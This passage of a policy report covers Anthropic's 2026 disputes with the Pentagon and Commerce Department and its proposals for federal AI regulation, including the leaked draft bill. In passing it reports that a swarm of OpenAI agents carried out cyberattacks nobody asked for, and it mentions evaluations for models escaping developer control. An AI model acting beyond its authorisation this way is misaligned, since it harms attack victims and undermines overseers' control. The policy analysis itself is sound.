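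The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., reached the opposite result in the second case on 25 September, by two votes to one. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to block work that its contracts allowed. He was concerned about how Anthropic might train a model before delivery, so the absence of a back door does not fully answer him. But almost any AI supplier could do the same, and Lin had found no real evidence that Anthropic would. The appeals judges had also been reluctant to manage military purchasing during an armed conflict when they refused to suspend the designation in April.

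The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring it from defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's database of civil rights cases. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

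### The export directive of June 2026

While both lawsuits were pending, the government used export controls against Anthropic itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department issued a directive that forced the company to take its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, offline. They returned on 1 July. An export rule could presumably shut the models down for Americans too because people in many countries use them over the internet.

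The administration blamed the export controls on Anthropic's behaviour after the release of Fable 5. A senior official said the company had been reckless in dealing with the model's vulnerabilities and had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). If Anthropic was slow to fix a dangerous flaw, the government had a fair reason to step in. But this account comes from one unnamed official, and it would be easier to judge if the government had published the flaw and the standard Anthropic allegedly failed to meet.

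Anthropic's likely objection has to be inferred from its earlier proposals, which put the company in an uncomfortable position. Anthropic, in its 2025 submission, and Clark, in his testimony, had both asked for export restrictions on certain model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to keep adversaries from acquiring powerful American systems. Withdrawing a product from its customers goes much further. Anthropic accepts that government should be able to block some dangerous models, but it wants legislation to define that power.

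The government also pressed OpenAI, which limited the release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the directive and this request amount to licensing in practice, although a June executive order had disclaimed any licensing requirement. According to Stan's *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (2026), Michael, the Pentagon official who had negotiated with Amodei, argued in October for using export controls to pressure AI labs and ruled out Anthropic's return to the Pentagon.

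## What AI laws has Anthropic asked for, and what do its critics say?

In 2024 Anthropic mainly wanted the law to make AI companies disclose how they test their models. By November 2026 Amodei wanted government to be able to stop a company from training a model. In October 2026 a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted leaked to the press, and safety advocates who often side with the company thought it was far too weak. Other critics, including an adviser to President Trump, think Anthropic asks for too much regulation and does so for its own benefit.

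### From disclosure to binding rules

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophes. Anthropic sent legislators proposed amendments. It wanted the state to hold companies responsible for actual catastrophes instead of deciding in advance which precautions they must take. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. About a month later, in *The case for targeted regulation*, Anthropic said it had been "positive" about the bill overall but that the bill was imperfect and had too little support.

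The essay asked for laws that would make companies publish their safety plans and risk evaluations, with some way of checking them. It also wanted regulators to push companies to write strong plans, though Anthropic wasn't sure how. Anthropic based the proposal on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stricter safeguards for more capable models. It preferred a federal law, with state laws as a backstop, and added that federal rules "could also serve to pre-empt state regulation". Preemption, in which federal law overrides state law, later caused the company a lot of trouble.

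In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explained why Anthropic had asked for so little. He argued that nobody knew in 2023 or 2024 what form the risks would take, so detailed rules could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Disclosure would produce the evidence for better rules later. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited Anthropic, which already published most of the information to be disclosed.

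The next year Congress considered overriding state AI laws without replacing them. Amodei opposed the proposed ten-year freeze in a New York Times essay on 5 June 2025 and asked for federal transparency rules instead, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*.

California tried again with SB 53, which Anthropic (2025) endorsed on 8 September. The bill required large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report on catastrophic risks before releasing powerful models, and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. It protected whistleblowers and fined companies that broke their own commitments. Much of this followed the advice of the state working group that Cuéllar had helped lead. Anthropic wanted more detail about tests and wanted regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed. Amodei later said the company had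 argued privately for a stronger bill than the one that passed, but he is the only source for that claim.

Anthropic's record in New York is less straightforward. When the state legislature passed a similar bill, the RAISE Act, in 2025, Clark said publicly that some of its key definitions were too broad or unclear. A year later, Amodei listed RAISE among the laws Anthropic had helped pass, along with SB 53 and Illinois's SB 315, which the company supported in early 2026. Both statements may be accurate, since the final RAISE Act differed from the bill Clark criticised.

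By June 2026, Amodei thought disclosure was no longer enough. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, and he took this as proof that the risks had arrived. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration can ground until they pass its tests. Anthropic published a detailed proposal, the Advanced AI Framework, the same week the Commerce Department forced the company to take two models offline.

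According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the framework would cover models that take more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train and whose developers have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Outside evaluators would test these models for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control, and AI that automates AI research. The government could block a model that posed a significant risk of catastrophe. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations.

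Amodei wanted the testing done by either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects. The company also said Congress should not preempt state laws unless it passed a law at least as strong as the framework, a condition that Quartz (2026) reported too.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, confirmed that the draft was Anthropic's and said the company had shared it with a small number of congressional offices. He called it a translation of the June framework into legislative language, though it followed the framework only loosely.

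*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that under Anthropic's draft bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and check the labs' models. A lab could pay its own evaluator as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it. But evaluators could certify themselves, and the government would neither license them nor set standards for their work. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected them to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

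Blocking a model would be hard. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would also have to come from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider the harm that blocking the model would cause to the developer, its users and the public. But Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, noticed that the draft doesn't tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

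The draft would override state rules on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting for frontier AI. That covers SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, the three laws Amodei had credited Anthropic with helping to pass. It would leave child-safety and civil-rights laws in place. State legislatures and courts could no longer suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, and Calvin thought this would probably make dangerous models harder to stop than under existing law.

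Congress already had another bill, the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LawAI says it came out of months of intense negotiation. Like Anthropic's draft, it would override the main state laws on frontier AI, but it sets standards for evaluators and makes a model easier to block. Hashim thought Anthropic's draft was better on company security, on models that escape containment and on automated AI research. The AI policy blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) that Anthropic's draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would displace so much state law.

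The draft also falls short of Anthropic's earlier demands. It is weaker than the June framework, so by the company's stated condition it should not override state law. In 2025 Anthropic wanted regulators to be able to update their rules, but the draft does not let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model.

### Amodei's November proposals

Amodei was already asking for more than the draft contained. In September, he had called for slower progress at every leading lab in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. Cimino said these ideas were too new for the draft, and that Anthropic was still working out whether they could become law.

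On 30 November Amodei set out five principles for legislation in a second essay. The table shows how they differ from the leaked draft.

| | Leaked draft, October | Amodei's principles, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Private evaluators who certify themselves | Government agencies, or private organisations they license |
| Grounds for a block | An imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries | "An unacceptable risk to the public" |
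| Who decides | A federal judge, without deference to the Commerce Department | Government, through a defined administrative process |
| What government can block | Release or use | Release, internal use and training |
| State law | Federal law replaces the main frontier AI laws | Federal law is mostly a minimum, and states can go further |

The biggest change is who has to act first. Under the draft, a model stays available until the Commerce Department wins in court, whereas under the November version an agency could apparently block it and the company would then have to challenge the decision. How much difference this makes depends on the threshold for what counts as unacceptable, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes no figure from Amodei for it. A bill could follow all five principles and still set that threshold very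 high.

Some of the November requests go well beyond testing. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they began training a frontier model or using one internally. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly an employee's access, much as bank supervisors sometimes do. Amodei also wanted limits on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes these limits as thresholds that a model could pass only with matching gains in safety and security.

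The most unusual request is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement. A lab that trained a much more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve the next one. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, though The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that it could grow, and research on safety and security is exempt. The company also postponed training its next model from November until at least January. Constantin's *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) quotes Amodei calling a delay of six weeks "very substantial".

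Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic can drop them. He argues that a law is therefore necessary, because a single company that refuses to cooperate could put the public at risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still opposes a pause in development, which he considers infeasible and undesirable.

Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, which improves the chances of a federal AI law. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto anything Congress passed.

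### Would the rules mostly hurt smaller companies?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). He argued that the costs of safeguards for advanced systems could weigh more heavily on smaller companies and independent developers than on large ones, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

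This is mostly wrong about direct costs. The June framework would cover Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. SB 53 exempts start-ups and smaller companies, and the November principles apply only to companies at or near the frontier. A start-up that builds an app on another company's model would not have to run tests or file reports. A company just above the threshold would pay relatively more than Google, but it would still have more than $500 million in AI revenue or a research budget above $1 billion.

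Sacks has a better argument about indirect costs. Many small companies rely on open-weight models, and a developer can't recall the weights once others have downloaded them. A strict test before release would therefore burden open models more than Claude, which Anthropic can change or withdraw. If fewer open models appeared, some of their users would presumably become Anthropic's customers. Anthropic's answer, from its 2024 essay, is that rules should depend on measured risk and neither favour nor disfavour open weights. That principle is fair, but it doesn't remove the practical difference between open models and Claude.

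Some critics go further and believe Anthropic is campaigning to ban Chinese open-weight models, which Amodei denies. They infer this from complaints like Anthropic's letter to the US government accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of distillation.

Regulation could also protect Anthropic from its largest rivals. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while his company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. A general slowdown could preserve that lead. But the waiting period would restrict the leader first, because the leader has the model most worth using to build the next one. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also responded favourably to the September plan, which suggests they didn't expect it to keep them in second place. Karpf also worries that the industry would end up regulating itself. Amodei wrote in November that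 "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

The best evidence for regulatory capture is the leaked bill, which is much weaker than the plan Sacks attacked. Under it, labs would pay evaluators who need no license, the government would struggle to block a model, and the main state laws would disappear. All of this would suit a large AI company. Hashim suggests instead that Anthropic was protecting itself after an erratic administration targeted it. The June export directive and the Pentagon dispute make this believable, and court review would protect OpenAI from political interference as much as it would protect Anthropic. But fear of the government doesn't explain the lax rules for evaluators.

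### Does Anthropic settle for too little?

Safety advocates had complained before the leak that Anthropic supports regulation in general but weakens particular bills. The SB 1047 amendments are the best-documented case because they are in writing. The fullest exchange about the leaked draft is between Cimino and Mowshowitz. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints Cimino's reply and responds to it.

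Cimino conceded most on preemption. He said the wording was "not precise enough" and that a new version would make clear that states can set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down a model. He also said that since 2024 Anthropic had supported overriding state safety laws only in exchange for a very strong federal standard. Anthropic's 2024 essay does not set that condition for preemption, so the company's position has probably hardened more than he suggested. Mowshowitz replied that the draft was nowhere near a very strong standard.

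On the power to block models, Cimino wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can when a workplace is dangerous, but also to guard against abuse. He accepted that the bar "can't be so high that the power never gets used". Mowshowitz answered that under workplace safety law a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. He also argued that government should take a dangerous model down first and argue afterwards, with a quick route to court, because mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. His approach is better for a real emergency. After the June export directive, Anthropic has good reason to insist on the quick route to court.

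Cimino defended the figures of $1 billion and 50 people by noting that they come from California law, though he was willing to revisit them. The comparison is misleading because SB 53 uses those figures to define the risks that companies must plan for and disclose, while the draft uses them to set how severe a danger must be before government can intervene. Cimino also said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. That is hard to reconcile with Stanciuc's account, in which no agency or official outside the Commerce Department's court process could suspend a model.

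Calvin then criticised Anthropic's behaviour more broadly, objecting among other things that its latest Responsible Scaling Policy no longer commits it to slow down or stop on its own if it can't show that the risks are under control. Anthropic had presented the policy in 2024 as a prototype for regulation. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and accepted that the company could have handled the draft bill better. He listed decisions that had hurt Anthropic, including its work on SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, its support for export controls and its refusal to sell to Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agreed that these had hurt the company a lot, but thought circumstances had forced Anthropic into several of them.

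The November essay met some of the objections. Amodei wrote that a federal bill should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it carelessly causes. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) strongly agreed with both points. The wording on state law came about six weeks after the leak, and the backlash probably influenced it.

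On 7 December Amodei said that some congressional offices had asked for the draft, that his team had gone beyond its task by writing a complete document, and that he had not read it himself. He called the preemption language too broad and said Anthropic's position on regulation was unchanged. This is a weak excuse, because he has made federal law central to his plans and lawmakers had received a draft that proposed much less than he says he wants. He plans to lobby in person from now on, both in Washington and in the states.
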